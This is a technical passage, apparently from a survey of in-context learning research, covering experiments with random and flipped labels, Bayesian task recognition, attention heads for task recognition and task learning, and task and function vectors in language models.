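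In a footnote, Min and colleagues mention a weakness in their classification results. With the direct method, three of the models were no better than guessing on many datasets even when the labels were correct, so random labels could hardly lower their accuracy on those datasets.

The effect also depends on the task. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) repeated the test on two models that accept audio. Shuffling the labels among the clips made the models' transcriptions noticeably worse, but they recognised emotions in speech about as well as before. It did not affect whether answers had the right format.

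### Task recognition as Bayesian inference

An earlier theory predicted something like this. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every training document has a hidden concept that shapes what comes next. Biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to infer the concept from the opening text. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model that makes the same inference predicts "Polish".

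The formula given earlier for task recognition averages the answers of the known concepts, and Bayes' rule supplies the weight of each concept $\theta$:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The prior, $p(\theta)$, reflects how common the concept was in training, and the likelihood, $p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)$, measures how well it fits the prompt.

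Suppose there are only two concepts, sentiment with the usual labels and sentiment with flipped labels, and the model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the usual ones. Suppose also that under either concept a demonstration has the expected label 80% of the time. A flipped demonstration then has a probability of 0.2 under the usual concept and 0.8 under the flipped one, so each one multiplies the odds by 0.25:

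| Flipped demonstrations | Odds for the usual labels | Probability of the flipped concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

Each correctly labelled demonstration multiplies the odds by 4. In a prompt with eight correct and eight wrong labels, the effects cancel and the odds stay at 9 to 1, so the model keeps giving the usual labels, as Min and colleagues observed.

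Prompts in which every label is wrong are harder to explain. If each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the usual labels by 0.25, 16 demonstrations would overcome a prior of up to about 4 billion to one. The models that kept giving the usual answers must have assigned flipped labels almost no prior probability, or must have updated much less on each demonstration than this example assumes. The theory doesn't specify the prior or the size of the update in advance, so it is easy to fit to a result afterwards.

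Xie and colleagues also had to account for the difference between prompts and training documents. A prompt might call Einstein German and then jump to Gandhi, which a biography would not do, and each such jump misleads the inference a little. They proved that the model still converges to the best answer as demonstrations accumulate, as long as the evidence within each demonstration outweighs the error from the jumps. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one then shrinks roughly as $e^{nr}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $r$, the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration, is negative. The inputs are evidence as well as the labels, so longer demonstrations help.

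The proof requires the prompt's concept to be one that the model met in training. Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, as it must if the examples only help the model recognize a concept from training. LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention heads, did better than transformers in these experiments. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, they reached 95.8%, compared with 84.7% for the largest transformer. In-context learning of this kind therefore doesn't require induction heads or any other form of attention.

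### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, defined the difference between task recognition and task learning more exactly. If a model only recognises the task, its answer does not depend on which input goes with which label:

$$p\big(y \mid x', \{(x_i,y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x', \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big).$$

The left side contains the input-label pairs, and the right side contains the inputs and the labels as separate collections. Task learning is what the model learns from how the inputs and labels are paired.

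They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. The first had correct labels, the second had random labels, and the third had abstract labels, such as numbers or letters, with no description of the task. The models tended to associate even "0" with "negative", so the abstract labels were reassigned to the classes for each prompt.

With random labels, accuracy barely depended on model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models did poorly and extra demonstrations did not help them, while large models improved steadily. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Min and colleagues had therefore described small models and short prompts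 fairly well, but the labels became more important as models and prompts grew.

The trend was weaker for harder tasks. Accuracy with abstract labels rose less steeply when the models judged whether one sentence followed from another than when they judged sentiment.

These prompts do not separate the two abilities completely. The abstract prompts remove both the task description and the familiar labels, so either change could cause a low score. A large model that learns from the pairs will also learn from random labels, which could hide an improvement in recognition. Pan and colleagues concede that learning a new labelling might be "an advanced form" of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern back to concepts from training. For example, sorting reviews by sentiment and giving the two groups arbitrary names may already be a familiar task.

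*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities also compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder test than random ones. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) flipped an increasing share of the labels in two-class tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped demonstrations would score below 50%.

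Flipping every label in the demonstrations lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, fairly close to the 9.7% it would have scored by reversing all its answers. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, so the demonstrations weakened the labels' usual meanings without replacing them.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override meanings emerges with scale, but their evidence for size alone is weaker than this suggests. The sizes of OpenAI's newer models were not public, and the team classed GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, as "small" because it behaved like the smaller models. However, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same trend in other model families, with larger models more easily influenced by flipped labels.

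Versions of PaLM that Google had trained to follow instructions never scored clearly below chance, even with every label flipped. With unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar", the same training raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-weight model by 9.6%. It therefore strengthened both the models' ability to learn new labels and their reliance on the labels' usual meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) partly undid this reliance by training models on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels. Those models became better at following flipped labels, although their extra training had included none.

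When "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels, small models lost much of their accuracy, while large models lost little. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, but well above chance with 540 billion.

More recent small models fall somewhere in between. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified the sentiment of film reviews correctly 92.5% of the time when the labels were right and 47.4% of the time when they were flipped. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't override the meanings of labels, and reports a "semantic override rate" of zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which no answer can do. The accuracy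 figures show that about half the answers followed the flipped demonstrations.

Gao and Gao measured a similar balance in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The demonstrations contributed about 2.7 to 2.9 nats to the margin, and the ordinary meanings of the labels contributed about 2.2 to 2.7 nats, so the two effects nearly cancelled when the labels were flipped.

### What accuracy had hidden

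Accuracy records only whether the model's top answer is right. If random labels lower the probability of the right answer from 95% to 60%, the log-probability falls by 0.46 nats, but accuracy doesn't change. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth therefore recorded probabilities as well as accuracy in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023). They tested LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most the prompt could hold.

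When a model did better than guessing with correct labels in its demonstrations, switching to random labels almost always made its predictions worse. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, random labels lowered the average log-likelihood of the correct label by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics, but by only 0.04 on one paraphrase task. Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect: the earlier study relied on accuracy, used at most 16 demonstrations, included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and used some tasks on which performance may have been close to chance.

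They also built a task that could not have been in any model's training data. Two of the authors supplied private messages they had sent each other, and the models had to identify which of them wrote a new message. All but one of the models beat random guessing, and the larger Llama 2 models did better than the smaller ones. Training may have taught a model what authorship is in general, but it could learn these two people's habits only from the messages paired with names in the prompt. Because task recognition alone cannot explain this result, it is the best evidence for task learning among the early label experiments.

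The models followed flipped labels more often than chance, but their predictions levelled off at a lower certainty than with the usual labels. Telling a model about the flip helped at first, but not once it had seen many demonstrations. Arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" took more demonstrations to learn than the usual labels and fewer than the flipped ones, and it made no difference which letter stood for which class. The Bayesian account predicts this ordering, because training gives a model a prior that favours the usual labels over the flipped ones and is neutral about which letter goes with which class.

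The levelling off fits less well, because if the flipped concept has any prior probability, enough evidence should eventually make it more probable than the usual one. Kossen and colleagues concluded that preferences from training have a permanent effect, but their prompts had no room for more demonstrations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model eventually followed flipped labels for financial news, though it needed many more demonstrations than it needed to adopt a persona. A formula for updating beliefs predicted the model's behaviour in held-out cases with a correlation of 0.96. Part of the levelling off may therefore have come from prompts that were too short.

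The order of the demonstrations is also a problem for the simple Bayesian account. In the worked example above, multiplying the odds by 4 eight times and by 0.25 eight times gives the same result in any order. But order mattered when Kossen and colleagues switched from the usual labels to flipped ones halfway through some prompts, and from flipped to usual in others. After equal numbers of each, the models favoured whichever labelling had come last. They seem to weigh recent evidence more heavily, whether or not the rest of their behaviour resembles Bayesian inference.

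Liu (2026) raises another objection in *In-Context Fixation*. Six models with up to 8 billion weights classified descriptions as dog or cat. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12% or less, although random labels reduced accuracy only a little. As Liu acknowledges, a Bayesian learner could reasonably infer from this prompt that the answer is always "cat".

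The objection rests on a second test, in which the labels came from a set of five nonsense words. Four models assigned 42–67% of their probability to those words and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense labels as uninformative. Such labels are uninformative about the mapping, but they still show which answers are in use, so a Bayesian learner could favour them too. The test does show that the label set can determine a model's answer even when the model has a sensible alternative.

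### Recognition heads and learning heads

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads behind each ability. Every label has a vector in the model's final matrix, and a head raises a label's logit to the extent that the head's output points along that vector. Together, the label vectors span a small subspace of the residual stream. If $a$ is a head's output at the last position and $P$ projects onto this subspace, the recognition score is the length of the part that falls inside it:

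$$\text{recognition}(a) = \lVert P a \rVert .$$

The learning score measures how far that part favours the correct label $y^*$ over the others:

$$\text{learning}(a) = \frac{\text{average over } y \neq y^* \text{ of } \; a\cdot(u_{y^*} - u_y)}{\lVert P a\rVert},$$

where $u_y$ is the vector for label $y$.

In a made-up example, the vector for "positive" is $(1,0,0)$, the vector for "negative" is $(0,1,0)$, and "positive" is the correct label. A head with output $(3,3,0)$ has a recognition score of about 4.24 but a learning score of 0, since it raises both labels equally. A head with output $(1,-1,4)$ writes mostly outside the subspace. Its recognition score is only about 1.41, but its learning score is also about 1.41, because the part inside the subspace raises "positive" and lowers "negative".

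The ablations are better evidence than the recognition and learning scores, which can both mislead. A head that lowers both labels equally gets the same recognition score as one that raises them. The learning score depends only on direction, so a head with almost no output can score highly.

Yang and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each of seven classification datasets and removed the top 3% of each kind, which is about 30 heads in Llama-3-8B. The prompts had eight demonstrations. They measured accuracy and the share of answers that belonged to the label set, which sets an upper limit on accuracy. They then repeated the ablations with two altered versions of the prompts. One scrambled the characters of the demonstrated sentences, so that "I like it" became something like "tkl iieI". The other replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1".

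| Heads removed | Ordinary prompts | Scrambled sentences | Replaced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition heads | Answers within the label set fall from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapses | Still a severe loss | Little effect |
| Learning heads | Accuracy falls by about 30%; answers within the label set fall by only about 10% | Little effect | Much the same loss as with ordinary prompts |

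With scrambled sentences there is no mapping to learn, so removing the learning heads has almost no effect. The result for replaced labels is harder to explain. Recognition heads that promote "positive" and "negative" apparently do little for "0" and "1", so other components must keep the answers within the new set. Yet Yang and colleagues describe recognition heads as shared across tasks, because these heads overlapped more across datasets than the learning heads did. They may be shared across familiar sets of label words but not arbitrary ones.

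Induction heads resembled recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, in roughly the top 20% for recognition but only in the top 50% for learning. Removing induction heads also had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. This suggests that some of the accuracy lost in Crosbie and Shutova's ablations may have been lost because the models failed to keep to the label set, rather than because they failed to find the right match.

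The learning heads are harder to interpret. At the last position they attend mostly to the query and much less to the demonstrated labels, which is odd for heads that are supposed to apply a mapping from the demonstrations. Earlier layers may already have gathered the mapping, or the heads may rely on knowledge from training, since a model can call a happy review "positive" without learning anything from the pairs. Pan and colleagues would count the second case as recognition, but Yang and colleagues limit recognition to staying within the label set and count any ability to choose the right label as learning. The test with replaced labels helps separate the use of training knowledge from learning from the prompt, because choosing correctly between "0" and "1" requires information from the prompt, and removing the learning heads still hurt performance.

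### Learning a mapping by lookup

Neither recognition nor learning, the two parts of this split, amounts to procedure learning. In recognition, the model identifies a task it already knows. In learning, as these experiments test it, the model connects sentences with labels, which it can do by lookup.

Suppose a prompt contains three pleasant reviews labelled "foo" and three unpleasant ones labelled "bar", and the query is a pleasant review. On some internal measure, the query has a similarity of 0.9 to each pleasant review and 0.2 to each unpleasant one. If each label's score is the sum of the query's similarities to the reviews with that label, "foo" gets 2.7 out of a total of 3.3, or 82%. If the experimenter swaps the labels, "bar" gets 82%. This method never infers a rule for what "foo" means. It could also attribute messages to their authors, provided that the measure of similarity captures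 writing style.

Looking up the labels of similar examples can work well on real text. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked language models to sort political texts into categories, and put the most similar labelled examples in the prompt for each text. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, these examples raised the score of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, from 0.548 to 0.774 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then gave each text the most common label among its retrieved examples, without using a language model. On the two datasets where retrieval had helped substantially, this recovered 74–93% of the improvement. The model may have used the examples in some other way, but most of the improvement was possible without inferring a rule.

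In the same study, Mishra and colleagues attached the written definition of each category to a different label and gave the model no demonstrations. On news reports of protests, 10.75% of Mistral-7B's answers matched the reassigned definitions and 55.80% matched the original labels. When the researchers relabelled the retrieved examples to agree with the new definitions, the models followed those definitions much more often. At least in this small model, written definitions rarely overrode the ordinary meanings of the labels without supporting examples.

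Following flipped labels could require a short procedure, in which the model works out the usual answer and then gives the opposite. This is easier to test when similar inputs often have different answers, because looking up a similar demonstration is then less useful. One such task asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, where changing a single step can change the answer. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that in-context learning alone did very badly on this task when the demonstrations swapped "yes" and "no". A model that had inferred the procedure should have done about as well as it did with the usual labels. This is only one task, but the result counts against the idea that models must be using such a procedure when they follow flipped labels elsewhere.

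Linear classification comes closer to requiring a rule. In this task, the label for a list of numbers depends on which side of a hidden boundary the list falls. Wei and colleagues found that sufficiently large models could learn it with unrelated labels. But nearby points usually lie on the same side, so a vote among neighbours would beat chance here too. The answer is also still one of the labels in the prompt, so the model could copy it.

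## What does a task vector contain?

A model that answers by looking up similar demonstrations needs access to them when it reaches the query. If it can still do the task when given only the query and one vector computed from the demonstrations, simple lookup does not explain its success. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023) and Todd, Li and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023) independently found that models often can. The first group called its vector a task vector, and the second called theirs a function vector.

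### Replacing the demonstrations with a vector

Hendel and colleagues proposed that in-context learning divides into two stages. If $S$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ the query and $T$ the transformer, their claim is

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S).$$

The early layers, $\mathcal{A}$, compress the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$. The later layers, $f$, apply $\theta$ to the query without attending to the demonstrations. An ordinary forward pass doesn't guarantee this separation, because the early layers can also attend to the query and the later layers can also attend to the demonstrations.

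A model completes the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" with "Yellow". Hendel and colleagues replaced "Corn" with an unrelated query, "Plum", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector. The model computed the vector without seeing "Corn", so the vector cannot contain the answer for corn, and the second prompt has no demonstrations to copy from.

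They tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as giving the next letter, translating a word, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. In seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, the vector preserved about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy. Without it, the models reached only 10–20%. The method worked best when $L$ was an intermediate layer.

In another test, they left demonstrations of one task in the prompt but inserted the vector for another. With demonstrations of the next-letter task and a vector for capitalisation, the model capitalised the query 77% of the time. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The model usually followed the vector, even though its later layers could still attend to the demonstrations.

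### Finding the heads that carry it

Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that bring this information to the end of the prompt. For each head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they averaged its output $a_{\ell j}$ at the last token over a set $P_t$ of prompts demonstrating task $t$:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

They then shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, which made the task hard to infer. On each shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

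$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f\big(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.15. They averaged the effects over prompts and tasks, selected the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads with the largest averages, and added up the outputs of those heads:

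$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{H}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

This sum is the function vector. GPT-J has 448 heads, and ten of them were enough. They attended mostly to the demonstrated answers.

Todd and colleagues added their vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrote the stream. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, in percent. Todd and colleagues used only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so 100 would mean a complete recovery of that performance.

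| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, vector added | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The vector recovers more on shuffled prompts, probably because they still show the format and the possible answers. It also works in ordinary prose. When GPT-J continued sentences of the form 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the opposite word from 0.3% to 67.7%.

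### Function vector heads and induction heads

Heads that attend to earlier answers seem very similar to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether they are the same heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored each head for induction by its attention on the random-token test described earlier, and for function vectors by the causal effect that Todd and colleagues defined. They then compared the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

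However, the heads' induction and function vector scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing the top induction heads can therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors. To control for this, when Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one type, they spared the top 2% of the other.

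With this control, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy only slightly in the larger models, while removing function vector heads still reduced it greatly. The two ablations had similar effects in the smallest model, and the difference grew with model size.

The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because they are scored on how much they raise the probability of the correct answer in few-shot tasks, whereas induction heads are scored on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others. Their result is good evidence about which heads matter, but not about what those heads compute. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function vector heads into "writers", which support the answer, and "cancellers", which oppose it.

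Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads through the training of seven models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and these scores fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

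Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may come to do several jobs at once, so that their attention spreads out and their induction scores fall. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores does so much damage. But some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction is at least not the only route to the mechanism. The copying-deprived model of Şahin and colleagues also suggests this, although their results don't show which heads it used for few-shot tasks.

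### A pointer or a description?

A country–capital vector can make a model answer "Cairo" for Egypt even if no demonstration mentioned either. The fact must come from the weights, so the vector only has to make the model retrieve it. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to function references in programming, where one part of a program calls by name a function defined elsewhere. They write that the vector "triggers the execution of a specific procedure" and does not perform the task itself. Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, as one would expect if the later layers have to carry out the task.

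On this reading, a working task vector is evidence of task recognition. It shows that the model has condensed the demonstrations into something that selects an ability, but not that it learned the ability from them. Todd and colleagues' English–French vector supports this reading. They derived it from translations of single words, but when they added it to ordinary text, the model sometimes finished the sentence in French. A pointer to a general ability to write French would explain this, but a description of the demonstrated mapping would not.

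The vector also contains information about the possible answers. When Todd and colleagues converted it directly into scores for the next token, the country–capital vector gave high scores to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the singular–plural vector gave high scores to plural nouns. But this information was not enough to make the vector work. A vector rebuilt to match the 100 highest-scoring tokens reached 4.8% accuracy on antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the original. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) used trained vectors and found that they transferred between tasks only to the extent that the tasks shared labels.

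In small transformers, researchers know which tasks the model was trained on, so they can test the pointer reading more directly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports on models that had memorised a fixed set of $K$ Markov chains, which are random sequences where each token's probabilities depend on the token before it. Inserting a vector from a sequence generated by chain B into a run on chain A made the model predict according to chain B. During training, the vector's information about which chain was in use rose towards $\log_2 K$ bits, the amount needed to pick one of $K$ chains. For eight chains that is 3 bits, which a model could use only if it had stored the chains in its weights. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) found that the abilities to encode the task in a vector and to use that vector emerge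 together during training.

While the evidence is still ambiguous, the vector may be a mixture. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small models on sequences such as rolls of biased dice. They found that the residual stream at position $t$ was close to

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

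where $\mu_t$ is the average over all sequences, $\theta_k$ is the vector for die $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are positive, sum to one, and closely follow the probability that Bayes' rule gives to each die. This is the Bayesian account of task recognition in geometric form. When Yan and colleagues set the weights to values of their own choosing, the models' predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of dice.

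### What would count as a new procedure

A vector that describes a new procedure would have to reflect the details of a rule that training hadn't taught. The rule in the earlier example was to reverse a word and double its last letter. A vector taken from demonstrations of that rule should make a model answer "nepp" to "pen" when the prompt contains no demonstrations. A vector from demonstrations that double the first letter after reversing should produce "nnep". Both vectors should also work on words longer than the demonstrated ones. If both produce "nep" for "pen", they probably point to ordinary reversal.

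Todd and colleagues came close to a test like this when they combined vectors by arithmetic. To get a vector for giving the capital of the last country in a list, they took the vector for giving the capital of the first country, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. In GPT-J, the combined vector produced the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten ordinary demonstrations and 15% for a vector extracted from such demonstrations. The same arithmetic reached only 6% accuracy on translating the last word into French, compared with 45% for demonstrations. Pointers to familiar operations can therefore sometimes be combined to perform a less familiar task. But the researchers chose the combination, so the result does not show that a model can work one out from demonstrations.

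Yan and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a vector can describe something new. Some of their small models could predict the rolls of dice that were not in their training data. On those sequences, the residual stream had almost no component along the vectors for familiar dice. It instead encoded statistics of the sequence in directions nearly at right angles to those vectors. Removing a few of these directions erased 96% of the improvement from context on new dice, but only 4% on familiar ones. Removing the familiar dice's directions erased all of the improvement on familiar dice and 12% on new ones.

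This vector lists how often each face has come up, which describes a new die, so it is more than an index of memorised tasks. But only the numbers are new, because the model had already learned in training the procedure of estimating frequencies and predicting from them. A vector that specified a new series of steps would be a much stronger result.

There is less evidence from pretrained language models. Yan and colleagues tested 12 models on 12 word tasks, such as English–French translation, and on variants made by applying an unnatural transformation to the input word or the answer. As demonstrations were added, ordinary prompts moved towards the vector for their task, while the variants stayed nearly at right angles to the familiar vectors, except in Gemma-3-4B. So the variants don't seem to be simple blends of the familiar tasks. But they didn't intervene on these models, so it is unclear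 what the variants' directions contain or whether the models depend on them.

### Where one vector is not enough

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from the real ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found something similar for function vectors. They let the last token attend to only the query and one demonstration at a time, and extracted a vector for each demonstration. A weighted sum of these vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the vector for the full prompt, and recovered most of that vector's effect on answers.

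The weights depend partly on how informative each demonstration is. In a capitalisation task, for example, "7 → 7" would fit copying just as well. Wang and colleagues found that function vector heads attend more to demonstrations that fit only one task, and that this preference becomes stronger when demonstrations can draw on earlier ones. Adding up evidence suits task recognition, but it is less clear how this could build a rule that emerges only from comparing several demonstrations, unless the comparison happens before the heads add up the evidence.

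If a vector really acts like one demonstration, there are mappings it cannot represent. In the gradient-descent derivation earlier, one demonstration with input $x$ and answer $y$, now both vectors, gives the matrix $W = y x^\top$, leaving out the step size. Its prediction for any query $x'$ is

$$W x' = (x \cdot x')\, y,$$

so every output is a multiple of $y$. Now suppose that the task is to swap two things, so that $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Since all outputs lie along one line, $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $Wy = cWx = c^2 x$, which equals $x$ only if $c$ is 1 or −1. The matrix can copy its input or reverse its sign, but it cannot perform any other swap. A blend of several demonstrations has the same limit.

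Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. The task vector scored 91% at changing letters to upper case and 99% at changing them to lower case. When each letter had to change to the opposite case, it scored 55%, while ordinary demonstrations scored 100%. The vector usually produced the right letter, but often in the wrong case. When the task was to translate English words into Italian and Italian words into English, the vector scored 47% and ordinary demonstrations 70%. Copying and antonyms were exceptions. The vector scored 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, as the algebra predicts if opposites behave roughly like reversed signs.

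The proof applies to simplified transformers without the softmax, so it doesn't establish the same limit for Llama. The pointer reading also explains the results, since copying and giving antonyms are familiar tasks that one pointer could select, whereas changing case in whichever direction is needed may require two. Inserting several vectors into prompts with a few demonstrations helped slightly. With four demonstrations, a 13-billion-weight Llama scored 67.2% on the swap tasks with no vector, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several.

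Tasks with longer outputs are another difficulty. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared fixed vectors with a method that adapts to the query. They divided each attention head's output $u$ into two parts:

$$u = w\,u' + b.$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of its attention that falls outside them, and $b$ is what it copies from them. The equation is exact for each prompt. They averaged $w$ and $b$ over a set of prompts and applied the averages, which they call a task operator, throughout the model on prompts without demonstrations. The operator's values are fixed, but its effect depends on the query because it rescales $u'$.

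The table shows the percentage of correct answers. All methods used eight demonstrations, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and task | No demonstrations | Few-shot | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, upper case | 0 | 100 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, reversing | 0 | 67.2 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, removing duplicates | 0 | 76.6 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
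| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 58.8 | 90.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reversing | 0 | 48.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, removing duplicates | 0 | 37.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 28.1 |

Fixed vectors did well on changing case but mostly failed at reversing. The operator came much closer to few-shot accuracy, even though its averages contain nothing about the query. A model can therefore condense the demonstrations of such a task without knowing the query, but the result doesn't fit into one vector. For reversing, the operator had to act on the tokens of both the query and the answer. When Xiong and colleagues limited it to the fixed parts of the prompt in Qwen3-4B, accuracy on reversing fell from 39.1% to 7.8%, while accuracy on translation did not fall.

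These results don't show that the models learned a new procedure. Removing duplicates and reversing are familiar operations, and a score of zero without demonstrations may only mean that the prompt didn't specify the task.

### Instructions and demonstrations

If each task had a single function vector, an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" should produce the same vector as a list of countries and capitals. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on 50 simple datasets. They extracted function vectors from written instructions with the method of Todd and colleagues, replacing that method's shuffled demonstrations with text that didn't describe the task. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no instructions or demonstrations.

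The heads that carried them were mostly different for instructions and demonstrations. The two kinds of prompt shared only seven of their top 20 heads in the Llama models with 3 billion weights, and four in those with 8 billion. Four is still about ten times the overlap expected by chance among 1,024 heads, so the two mechanisms are not wholly separate. In the shared heads, the outputs for instructions and demonstrations became more alike in later layers.

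Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector. Davidson and colleagues also note that their method may have missed a common representation. Different vectors can trigger the same ability, so the difference between them is compatible with task recognition. But it is evidence against the idea that a function vector contains the task itself, independent of how the prompt presented it.

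## How does a model find the right invented label for a new sentence?

In the restaurant example, the model can get the link between "bar" and unpleasant reviews only from the prompt. Researchers have tried to trace that information from one component of the model to the next.

In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) proposed that the model works in three steps. It summarises each demonstrated text, merges the summary into the label token that follows it, and then copies the labels whose summaries resemble the query's. In Llama-3-8B, blocking attention from the label tokens to the end of the query lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, while blocking random connections hardly changed it. But removing the demonstrations lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the demonstrations also helped in some other way. The labels were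 ordinary words, which let the model answer partly from what it already knew.

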